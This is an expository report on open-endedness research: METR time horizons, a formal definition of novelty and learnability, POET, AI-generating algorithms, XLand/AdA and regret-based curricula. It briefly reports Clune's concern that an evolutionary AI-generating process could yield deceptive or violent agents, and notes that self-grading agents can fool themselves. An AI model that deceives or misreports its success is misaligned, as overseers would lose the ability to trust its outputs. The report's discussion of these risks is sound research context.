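# Open-endedness research: AI agents that set their own goals and curricula

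## What open-endedness means and what self-direction requires

Open-endedness research, a part of artificial intelligence and artificial life, studies systems that keep producing new things without a fixed final objective. The usual examples are biological evolution and human technology, neither of which has worked towards a single target or stopped producing new things. Researchers try to build software that behaves similarly. Some evolve populations of programs, some train one agent on tasks that an algorithm keeps generating, and others let a large language model choose what to try next. The most ambitious version is what the computer scientist Jeff Clune calls an "AI-generating algorithm", which would itself learn the architectures, learning rules and training environments that people now design.

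Open-endedness research is relevant to today's frontier agents, the most capable language models connected to tools that let them act, because most tests of these agents leave out self-direction. A typical test gives the agent a goal, a prepared workspace and a check for success. The tester has already decided what is worth doing and what counts as having done it, so the score measures only how well the agent pursues the goal it was given.

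### Long tasks and given goals

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and METR explicitly rejects the common reading that it measures how long an agent can work unattended. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November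 2026. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a third-hand figure, and estimates near the top of METR's range have been imprecise before. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, the central estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

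Even if the estimate of a week is right, it is little evidence of whether an agent can choose its goals. METR builds its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, partly so that they are fair to both humans and agents, and a program scores the result. METR's researchers acknowledged in their original paper that the constraints of automatic scoring "tend to reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments", a passage that Witkin quotes against them in *Against the METR graph*. Lee points out that in ordinary workplaces it may be unclear which task needs doing, the goal may shift halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

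A week of work contains dozens of smaller goals that nobody spells out, so completing it is real evidence that an agent can plan. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the last one. An agent that finishes such a task has picked, ordered and checked many subgoals. But those subgoals matter only because they serve an overall goal that came from outside, so finishing the task doesn't show what the agent would have picked if it had been given no overall goal.

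The November update did include some work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a result can clear the bar without being useful, but the ratings have improved.

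Figures from inside the laboratories come closer to real work because they cover messier tasks than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such company data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Because a researcher still assigned the tasks, low scores are stronger evidence against the agents' reliability than against their self-direction. The evidence on how well agents choose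 what to work on is mostly testimony. OpenAI's staff still rate themselves above the agents at picking promising directions, according to a Russian trade-press account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), but one of them doubted that the advantage would last.

### Novelty and learnability

A better test requires an account of what it means to keep producing worthwhile new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, offers a formal definition. A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which may be aircraft designs, programs, or successive versions of a game-playing agent. An observer $O$ watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it, and $\hat{X}_t$ is the model's prediction after seeing the artifacts up to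 time $t$. A loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error in that prediction of the artifact produced at a later time $T$. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment $t$, take any later artifact, and a still less predictable one lies further on. Learnability is the condition

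$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the target $T$ stays fixed while the observer's history grows. An observer who keeps studying the sequence must predict the coming artifact better than one who stops.

A television showing random static meets the learnability condition but not the novelty condition. In a simplified version, the screen is a single pixel that turns black or white with equal chance, and the loss is the observer's surprise in bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. An observer that starts out expecting white nine times in ten has an average loss of 1.74 bits per frame. After some viewing, its estimate moves to seven in ten and its average loss falls to 1.13 bits. The estimate eventually settles at one half, where the loss is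 exactly 1 bit, the lowest average possible. The static is learnable because a longer history lowers the loss. Novelty requires later frames to be harder to predict for an observer that has stopped learning. An observer fixed at the seven-in-ten stage has the same expected loss, 1.13 bits, on the next frame and on the millionth, because all frames come from the same distribution. Hughes and colleagues say the static stops being novel once the observer's model has converged, but by the inequality they give, it is not novel even at the first frame.

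This differs from everyday usage. A report of a talk Hughes gave the following year, Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), describes the noisy television as "novel but useless", but under the definition static lacks novelty.

If someone with a remote control occasionally switches the television to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution, such as mostly black or stripes, each switch can surprise the observer again. Hughes and colleagues therefore grant that the observer may experience novelty. (Strictly satisfying the inequality would require the channels to grow stranger over time, because one arbitrary channel is on average as surprising as the next.) But the sequence isn't learnable, because the earlier channels have no connection with the next one. An observer who has seen ninety-nine channels predicts the hundredth no better than one who has seen five.

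The definition contains no term for interestingness, the quality that makes a new thing worth pursuing beyond its being different. Hughes and colleagues put it into the observer's loss, so an artifact's interesting features are the ones the loss counts. They require only that the loss be fixed in advance and without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could throw the artifacts away, make up better ones, and credit the system with them. This keeps the definition simple, but anyone building an open-ended system still has the hard task of finding a loss that tracks what people care about.

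Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on who is observing it. The paper's example is a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but learns nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and learns from them, so for the student the machine is open-ended. A superintelligent alien who knows all of aeronautics finds nothing new in them. The definition allows any observer, so that it covers biological evolution and machines beyond human ability, but the paper treats humans as the most important class of observers, for reasons of usefulness and safety.

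The time span matters as much. Any real observer watches up to some limit $\tau$, and a system may satisfy both conditions within that limit but fail beyond it. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns in a large family of simulated tasks and whose novelty levels off after about a month of training. The limit may also come from the observer. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles in a good order keeps finding new and learnable material until their memory is full. After that, having read about derivatives no longer makes the article on the chain rule easier, so the articles stop being learnable.

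An earlier definition, by Olivier Sigaud and colleagues in 2023, also depends on an observer. As Hughes and colleagues quote it, a process is open-ended for an observer if, after any given moment, it eventually generates a token that is new from that observer's perspective. Hughes and colleagues treat this perspective as a model learned from the history so far, and a token as new if the observer's current model can't predict it. This excludes white noise. Under the earlier definition, an observer who counted every pattern of television static as new would have to call the static open-ended.

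The stricter wording also has problems. Taken literally, learnability requires every artifact to help with every later one, so a single uninformative artifact disqualifies the whole sequence. The history of technology would probably fail this test. It is also impossible to confirm, by observing a system for a finite time, that something less predictable always lies ahead. The definition is more useful for describing what to look for than for measuring it, and the paper that introduced it relies on verbal argument when applying it to existing systems.

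Two of those applications matter for frontier agents. The first concerns foundation models, the large networks trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots and agents. Hughes and colleagues hold that these models are not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data. A fixed dataset, like the plain static, has a fixed distribution, and the surprises stop once the observer has learned it. They concede two exceptions: retraining on new data shifts the distribution, and a model can recombine whatever enters its context, the text it is currently working from, provided that something external tests the results. An agent that runs code, reads the output and keeps notes constantly relies on the second exception, so the 2024 conclusion about models alone does not settle whether agents in 2026 are open-ended.

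The other application is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which they count as open-ended for human observers. As it trained, it developed winning ways of playing that experts would have thought improbable. People who studied its games improved, but further training still produced play that beat them. But people had fixed the board, the rules and the condition for winning, so AlphaGo did not choose its own goal. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without any self-direction, and an agent that sets its own goals can fail to satisfy it if those goals are all much the same. Self-direction needs a separate account, parts of which predate language models.

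### Curiosity, self-set goals and stepping stones

Most of that older work uses reinforcement learning. An agent acts in a real or simulated environment, receives observations and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Normally a person sets the agent's goal by writing the rule that determines the reward.

Intrinsic motivation means deriving some of an agent's reward from its own learning. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for encountering things that its model of the world predicted badly. This sends the agent to unfamiliar places, but it also keeps it watching the television, where its prediction error stays at one bit per frame however long it watches. He then proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea for robots in the 2000s under the name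 of learning progress. Their learner tracks how fast its errors are falling in each kind of activity and spends its time where they fall fastest, which steers it away from what it has already mastered and what it cannot learn. In the notation of the definition, the reward for prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$, and the reward for learning progress resembles $\ell(t,T) - \ell(t',T)$, the drop in error that a longer history brings.

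Static gives no learning progress once the observer has settled on a probability of one half, so the agent leaves. The switching television is a harder case because, if each channel lasts long enough, the agent learns something after every switch and collects reward each time, although nothing it learns carries over to the next channel. Learning progress over a short window is therefore a local proxy for learnability, and it does not measure whether the learning accumulates.

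In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues use "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate their own goals and practise them. Such an agent needs a way to represent goals, a rule for picking the next one (learning progress is a common choice), a policy that takes the chosen goal as an input, and a test of whether it reached the goal. Hughes and colleagues cite this work for the idea that the sequence of goals can itself be open-ended. How open-ended it can be depends on where the goals come from. If the designer has defined goals as positions that a robot's hand can reach, the agent can choose freely among those positions but can't set itself the goal of building a tower.

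Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that for ambitious goals the measure of progress often misleads. In one kind of maze, the exit lies just behind a wall near the start, but the only route to it first leads far away. A search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck at the wall. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It compares what each candidate does with what its contemporaries and an archive of earlier candidates did, keeps those that differ most, and breeds new ones from them. Since bumping into the same wall soon stops being new, the search spreads through the maze and finds the exit along the way. The positions far from the exit were stepping stones, results of little value in themselves that make a later and better one reachable. A search that scored by the objective would have discarded them as steps backwards.

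The argument is strong where the space of behaviours is small enough, as in a maze, that the trivial ways to be different run out. In the space of all programs or all sentences, there are endless ways to be different that lead nowhere, so somebody has to decide which differences count. In Lehman and Stanley's method, the designer decides by choosing how to compare behaviours (in a maze, by where the robot ends up). Hughes and colleagues say the main difficulty in the field's history has been regularly producing artifacts that are both new and interesting to people. They expect foundation models to ease it, because models trained on vast amounts of human writing have absorbed some sense of what humans find interesting. That is still a hope, and because the model's sense of what is interesting comes from people, it is unclear whose judgment an agent built on the model is using when it picks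 a goal.

### Six questions for comparing systems

Self-direction, then, consists of choosing one's own goals, judging their worth and difficulty, checking success, keeping what was learned, and changing course. A system may have one of these abilities and lack the rest, and calling it "autonomous" or "open-ended" does not specify which. This report uses six questions to examine these abilities separately and compare systems. The questions do not come from the works above.

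1. Who supplied the world in which the agent acts, and with it the limits of what can happen there?
2. Who supplied the goals? An agent that picks from a designer's menu differs from one that writes the menu.
3. Who judged which goals were worth pursuing? This may be a formula such as learning progress, a language model's sense of the interesting, or a person.
4. Who checked success? A program, a simulator or another model can do it, and an agent that marks its own work can also fool itself.
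5. Where was the gain stored: in the network's weights, in an archive, in a library of saved programs, or nowhere?
6. Where did progress stop, and what stopped it?

People gave AlphaGo its world, its goal, the goal's worth and the check on whether it was met, all contained in the rules of Go. Self-play supplied opponents that grew stronger along with the player. The gain went into the weights of a network, but the game limited how far it could go. Hughes and colleagues note that this kind of self-play cannot by itself yield science that combines distant fields. For an agent on one of METR's tasks, people again supply the world, the goal, its worth and the check, through the task they wrote and the program that scores it. But the score goes into METR's chart, and the model starts its next task with the same weights as before.

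## POET: obstacle courses and walkers that evolve together

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that changes the environment as well as the agents, whereas AlphaGo's self-play produced stronger opponents on the same board. A run starts with one flat stretch of ground and one untrained two-legged walker. After about ten days of computing, it has produced a varied collection of obstacle courses, many of them with a walker that can cross them. The researchers, then at Uber AI Labs, wanted to know whether an algorithm that builds its own curriculum could teach skills that neither direct training nor a hand-built curriculum could.

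### The walker, the terrain and the main loop

The world is a two-dimensional side view, adapted from an existing test called Bipedal Walker Hardcore. A robot with a hull and two legs has to get from the left end of a course to the right. A small neural network controls its hips and knees. The network reads 24 numbers, ten of them from rangefinders that detect the ground and obstacles and the rest about the body's own position and movement. At each time step the walker receives the reward

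$$r = 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque},$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it has moved forward. The other two terms are small charges for tilting and for motor effort. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker has solved a course when it reaches the far end with at least 230 points, which takes a reasonably efficient gait.

A short list of numbers describes each terrain's ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, its number of steps, and the roughness of its ground. POET keeps a population of pairs, each with one terrain and one walker, and repeats three operations.

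1. It creates new terrains. POET picks parents from the terrains whose walkers score at least 200, copies them and randomly changes some of the numbers, for example by raising the stumps a little. Each of the 512 candidates gets a copy of its parent's walker, and POET discards the candidate unless that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This filter is the minimal criterion. POET ranks the remaining candidates by novelty, meaning the average distance between a candidate's numbers and those of the five most similar terrains, past or present. It then looks for the best available walker for each top candidate and applies the minimal criterion again, in case that walker finds the terrain too easy. When the population is full, the oldest pairs leave it, but their terrains stay in an archive for later novelty comparisons.

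2. It trains every walker on its own terrain. The method, called evolution strategies, tries out $n = 512$ randomly perturbed copies of the walker's network weights $\theta$ and shifts the weights towards the perturbations that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $E$ is the score on that terrain, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

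3. It attempts transfers. At regular intervals POET runs each walker on the other terrains, both unchanged and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

The idea of a minimal criterion came from earlier work by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, who evolved mazes together with networks that solve them. Their algorithm kept a maze only if some current network could solve it, so difficulty could rise only by drift. POET also keeps terrains that no walker can finish yet, as long as some walker gets far enough to have something to improve. The criterion is a rough measure of learnability because it uses a walker's current score, and a middling score doesn't guarantee that more training will raise it.

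### One walker's detour

One case from the paper shows how a transfer can help. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, and at iteration 400 it scored 298. POET then mutated the terrain into one with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling and scored 207. Over several hundred iterations the copy learned to stand up and jump, and by iteration 1,175 it scored 304 among the stumps. POET then tried it on the original flat ground, where it scored 311 and replaced the crouching walker. After more training there, it scored 349. These scores come from the team's announcement, *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019).

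The researchers also trained the original croucher on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfers switched off. It reached a score of 309 and never stood up. The crouch is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Crouching worked poorly on the stumps, so the walker learned to stand up there. The harder terrain was a stepping stone to a better solution on the easier one. A curriculum that only gets harder would have missed that solution because it never returns to easier terrain.

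However, the flat course was already solved at 298 points, so this transfer made a competent walker more efficient but did not help solve a new course. Three complete runs without transfers provide better evidence that transfers matter. Wang and colleagues call a terrain extremely challenging if its stumps, gaps and roughness all exceed, respectively, 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times their values in the original test. The ordinary runs created and solved such terrains, but the runs without transfers solved none.

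Transfers were also frequent. Each ordinary run checked about 19,000 times whether a walker from another course should replace the current one, and about half the checks ended in a replacement. The team later concluded that many of these replacements were false positives caused by noisy scores. With a stricter test, the replacement rate fell from 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same variety and difficulty with about a fifth less computation.

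### Two attempts to do without POET

The simplest alternative to POET is to train a new walker directly on a hard terrain. The team took five terrains that POET had created and solved, and ran the same training method from scratch five times on each, for up to 16,000 steps. The best score on any of them was 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to approach the first serious obstacle and stop, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses almost none. The same method had earlier coped with the original test, so the optimiser was not simply too weak. As in the maze where searching for the exit fails, these terrains reward a first move that leads nowhere. The experiment shows that a walker needs intermediate steps, but not whether a person could have designed them.

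To find out, Wang and colleagues built a curriculum that led directly to each target terrain. It began on flat ground, and whenever the walker scored 200, each obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one notch towards its final value. The curriculum used as much computing as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. It often reached terrains that met one of the three difficulty thresholds, but it fell well short on those that met two or three. On these harder terrains, the direct path missed steps that POET had found by pursuing several branches and moving walkers between them.

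That is good evidence against one natural way of building a curriculum, but weaker evidence against human design in general. The hand-built version had a single walker and never made an obstacle smaller again, and a patient designer could have changed both. The comparison also favours POET because every target was a terrain it had already solved. POET was not given a target chosen in advance, and the paper acknowledges that POET is not guaranteed to reach one. The matched budget also apparently left out the branches of the population that led nowhere, although exploring such branches is part of searching without a target.

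### Enhanced POET

The first version could only vary a few kinds of regular obstacle, each up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground's height there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so landscapes begin flat or sloping and become more intricate. In principle, the network can describe any landscape.

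Comparing two such networks number by number would reveal little about whether their landscapes pose different problems, so the team needed a new measure of novelty. The new measure runs every past and present walker on a terrain, clips very low and very high scores because outright failure and easy success reveal little, and then ranks the walkers by score. The more a terrain changes the ranking, the more novel it is. For example, suppose there are five walkers, with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.25, and one walks with a leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground, so that walker comes last there, but among high stumps it comes first and the other four each drop one place. The distance between the two terrains is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 4 \times 0.25^2} \approx 1.12$. Two terrains that look quite different but produce the same ranking have a distance of zero. The measure uses no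 facts about stumps or gaps, so it could work in any setting where agents receive scores. On the old terrains, it matched the variety and difficulty produced with the hand-made measure but required 82% more computation.

The paper also proposes measuring whether an open-ended system is still making progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A terrain counts if it passes the minimal criterion when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. This excludes terrains that are impossible or too easy for an earlier walker.

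The team compared the two versions over 60,000 iterations, with five runs of each. The curves rose together at first, but the original's curve levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because that version was running out of new combinations of stumps, gaps and roughness. The enhanced version's curve kept rising almost in a straight line, slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attributed the slowdown to harder terrains, which take longer to solve before they can produce offspring. The two versions differed in terrain encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule. But in separate tests on the old terrains, neither the new measure nor the new rule made POET's output more varied or more difficult, so the encoding probably accounts for most of the difference.

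The team repeated the earlier controls on 15 terrains from these runs, adding a second, widely used training algorithm and a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat to full height. Both direct training and the curriculum could solve terrains from early in a run but did significantly worse than POET on later ones.

How much a rising ANNECS curve proves depends on what counts as new. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), which builds on POET, describes the metric as intuitively capturing how much "interesting new content" an algorithm generates. Strictly, it counts terrains that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the system's own walkers and that were later solved. The walkers therefore serve as the observer in the definition by Hughes and colleagues, but their abilities are narrow. When the team tested the walkers from the first 80 terrains of a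 run on all 80, none could handle most of them, and walkers often did poorly even on terrains older than their own. Such specialized walkers may find a slight variation on an old terrain difficult, and that variation would add to the count once solved. Walkers with more general skill would probably have produced a lower curve.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

POET was also a first step in a larger plan. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to artificial intelligence at or above the human level. Most researchers follow what he calls the manual path, in which people discover the components of intelligence one at a time and must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn the components itself. Clune argues mainly from history. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent years designing visual features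 by hand, until networks that learned their own features began to perform better around 2012. He also points to biological evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence, though evolution required an enormous amount of computation.

The plan has three pillars:

- learning the architecture of neural networks, meaning how their parts connect;
- learning the learning algorithms, so that a system gets better at learning new tasks;
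- generating effective learning environments, including the rewards that define success in them.

POET belongs to the third of Clune's pillars, generating learning environments, which he considers the least studied and probably the hardest. It doesn't address the other two, learning architectures and learning algorithms, because the walkers' network layout and training rule are fixed. It also covers only part of the third, because it generates terrains but not rewards.

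Clune expects the search for environments to work better without a final target. He notes that selecting bacteria by their IQ test scores would be useless, because they would all score zero until something like a child's intelligence had already evolved. Instead, he suggests favouring environments that are neither too easy nor too hard, and that agents with experience elsewhere learn faster than beginners do. POET's minimal criterion roughly covers the difficulty condition. The experience condition should exclude puzzles that are hard but unrelated to anything else. POET has no equivalent, because all its terrains already share one physics and one task. Clune calls these ideas a starting point and doubts that any of them will simply work.

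He thinks this route is more likely than the manual one to arrive first, though with high uncertainty, and that it is also more dangerous. Researchers would have less control over the values of the agents that emerged, and a process that rewarded ruthless competition could produce deceptive or violent ones. POET produced nothing close to such agents, but the concern follows from the plan's main attraction, that people would specify less of the result.

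### How endless is it?

The 2019 paper's subtitle describes POET as "endlessly generating increasingly complex and diverse" environments. The original version stopped producing new ones after roughly 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still producing them at 60,000, but Wang and colleagues expect it to stop once no new course is physically possible for the walker to cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". That claim is difficult to test because every run takes place in some domain, so a stall can always be attributed to the domain instead of the algorithm.

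POET has several built-in limits. The walker's body never changes, so some gaps will always be too wide for it. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) relaxes this limit by evolving the body along with the controller, but the physics and the task of moving to the right are still fixed. A fixed world limits what the agents can learn, as it does in self-play at Go. Clune notes that POET's simulator can't produce doors, swimming, chess or mathematics. He proposes an encoding that can express any possible learning environment. A later system, OMNI-EPIC, moves in that direction by having a language model write environments as program code.

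Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, reports that Rui Wang, POET's first author, liked to leave it running overnight and never knew what he would find in the morning. But the walkers can't turn down a terrain, ask for another or decide to move. The outer algorithm makes those decisions using random mutation, score limits set by the researchers and a formula for novelty. It assesses difficulty and uses transfers when a line of training is stuck, but it never sets a goal other than walking to the right, and the simulator's score determines whether a walker has succeeded. POET stores what it gains in the weights of many separate walkers, so a longer run yields a larger collection of specialists rather than one walker that can do more.

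## XLand: curricula that aim for useful difficulty

DeepMind presented XLand, a simulated 3D environment, in 2021. In 2023 it presented AdA, an agent trained in the successor environment, XLand 2. Unlike POET's specialists, AdA is a single network trained on a huge range of tasks. XLand 2 has about 25 billion task variants, and an agent learns little from those it has mastered or those far beyond its ability, so the choice of tasks is important. POET handled the same problem with fixed score limits. Later researchers looked for a formula for how much an agent can still learn from a task. The most influential candidate has been regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the agent's score.

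### A teacher that picks levels

Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced the framework, called unsupervised environment design, in 2020. A designer supplies an environment with free parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and each setting of the parameters is a level. A teacher algorithm picks levels, and a student algorithm learns to collect as much reward as it can on them. The design is "unsupervised" in that nobody specifies a final level for the student to work towards.

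The methods differ mainly in what the teacher tries to achieve. The simplest, domain randomisation, just draws levels at random. Another option is a teacher that seeks plain difficulty by minimising the student's score. As Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out, such a teacher does best by making levels completely unsolvable, which leaves the student nothing to learn. Regret removes that incentive:

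$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $U$ is the expected score, $\pi$ is the student's policy and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible policy for that level. Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0. If walls completely enclose the goal, the student and the best policy both score 0, so the regret is 0 even though the maze is as hard as possible. A solvable maze that the student completes one time in five has a regret of 0.8, and one it always completes has a regret of 0.

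The teacher maximises regret and the student minimises it, which gives the minimax-regret objective

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither of the two can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If they reach one, the student is guaranteed to be able to solve every solvable level, provided that failure never earns a higher reward than success, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026).

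However, training may never reach such an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, consider this unlikely when both teacher and student are neural networks. They also describe "regret stagnation", which can occur even when regret is calculated exactly. Suppose the student's limited view of a level keeps its score at 0.7 out of a possible 1. The regret then stays at 0.3 however long the student practises, and a teacher that maximises regret will choose this level over one with a regret of 0.2 where the student could still improve. The problem is similar to that of the curious agent stuck in front of television static.

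### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Computing regret exactly requires the best possible policy for every level, which is usually unavailable, so practical methods estimate it.

Dennis and colleagues proposed the PAIRED algorithm along with the framework. PAIRED trains a second agent, called the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the student's. The teacher, a neural network, receives this difference as its reward. It therefore learns to build levels that the antagonist can solve and the student can't, rather than impossible levels, which give it no reward.

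The estimate depends on the antagonist being good at something the student is not, but both agents learn from the same levels. Mead and colleagues tested this with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. An antagonist that has never needed a key will probably fail those mazes too. The difference between their scores is then zero, so the teacher gets no reward for building more of them. PAIRED did about as well as random levels on ordinary mazes and extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

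Prioritised level replay (PLR) has no learned teacher. It generates random levels, runs the student on them, scores each one and stores the highest-scoring ones. It then trains the student on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it has not replayed recently. The score is again an estimate of regret. Its two common versions both use the student's value function $V(o_t)$, which predicts how much more reward the student will collect after seeing observation $o_t$.

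Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest score the student has ever reached on the level, $R_{\max}$, as a substitute for the best possible score:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\bigr).$$

Positive value loss (PVL) averages the moments in an attempt when events turned out better than the student had predicted:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Bigr), \qquad \delta_k = R_k + \gamma V(o_{k+1}) - V(o_k).$$

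Here $\delta_k$ is the student's prediction error at step $k$, and the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ give later steps less weight. Mead and colleagues remark that PVL seems a poor match for regret, because a level the student finds hard should more often turn out worse than predicted.

ACCEL adds mutation to PLR. It makes small random edits to levels that scored highly, such as adding a box to a puzzle, and then scores the edited levels. New levels can build on earlier ones, as POET's terrains did, but ACCEL trains a single student on all of them.

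### AdA's month of novelty

A task in XLand 2 combines a world layout with one of many games. AdA's training prioritised tasks by their learning potential, for which Hughes and colleagues cite work on prioritised level replay. As training went on, AdA could handle a growing set of environments held out of its training, some on the first attempt and others after a few tries, and these required increasingly complex skills. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as human-level adaptation to new 3D tasks. It is better evidence of general skill than POET's specialised walkers provided, but the comparison with people covers only how well AdA picks up an unfamiliar game it is given, not whether it would have chosen a game worth playing.

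Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended for an observer who watches successive versions and tries to predict what the next one can do. New abilities keep appearing, and the prioritisation of tasks makes them appear in an order the observer can follow. But the novelty levels off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to a task space that isn't rich enough and a network that is too small. AdA's ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, support both explanations, since a larger network and more tasks each let the agent generalise to a wider range of environments. They conclude that with ten times the computing power AdA would "almost certainly" not remain open-ended, and that sustaining open-endedness would take both a richer environment and a more capable agent. This is a projection from a curve that had started to flatten, but the ablations make it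 credible because they identify two limits that longer training would not remove.

Even 25 billion task variants could run short of novelty within a month, because a large number of variants can still differ very little. For example, there are more than $10^{30}$ ways to place 60 walls on a 13 by 13 grid, a standard test for these methods, but the problem in every one of those mazes is the same, to find the goal.

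### Testing the regret estimates

A curriculum of this kind also depends on whether its score finds useful tasks. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked this for MaxMC and PVL in worlds much smaller than XLand 2. They compared both with a simpler measure, the learnability score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on a level. The factor $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to reinforce, and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it is highest where the student is least consistent.

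| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Regret if the level is solvable, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures agree on mastered levels and disagree most on levels the student never solves. If such a level is solvable, regret ranks it highest. Learnability gives it 0 whether it is solvable or not, so the score needs no knowledge of which levels are possible. (Absolute Zero, a later system in which a language model writes its own training problems, uses a related difficulty reward.)

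Rutherford and colleagues ran the test on a simulated robot that navigates an 11-metre map with a laser rangefinder. They took the best student trained by PLR with MaxMC and assembled 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it ranked many solved levels alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspect the value function is at fault, since a robot that sees only its surroundings cannot predict its reward well.

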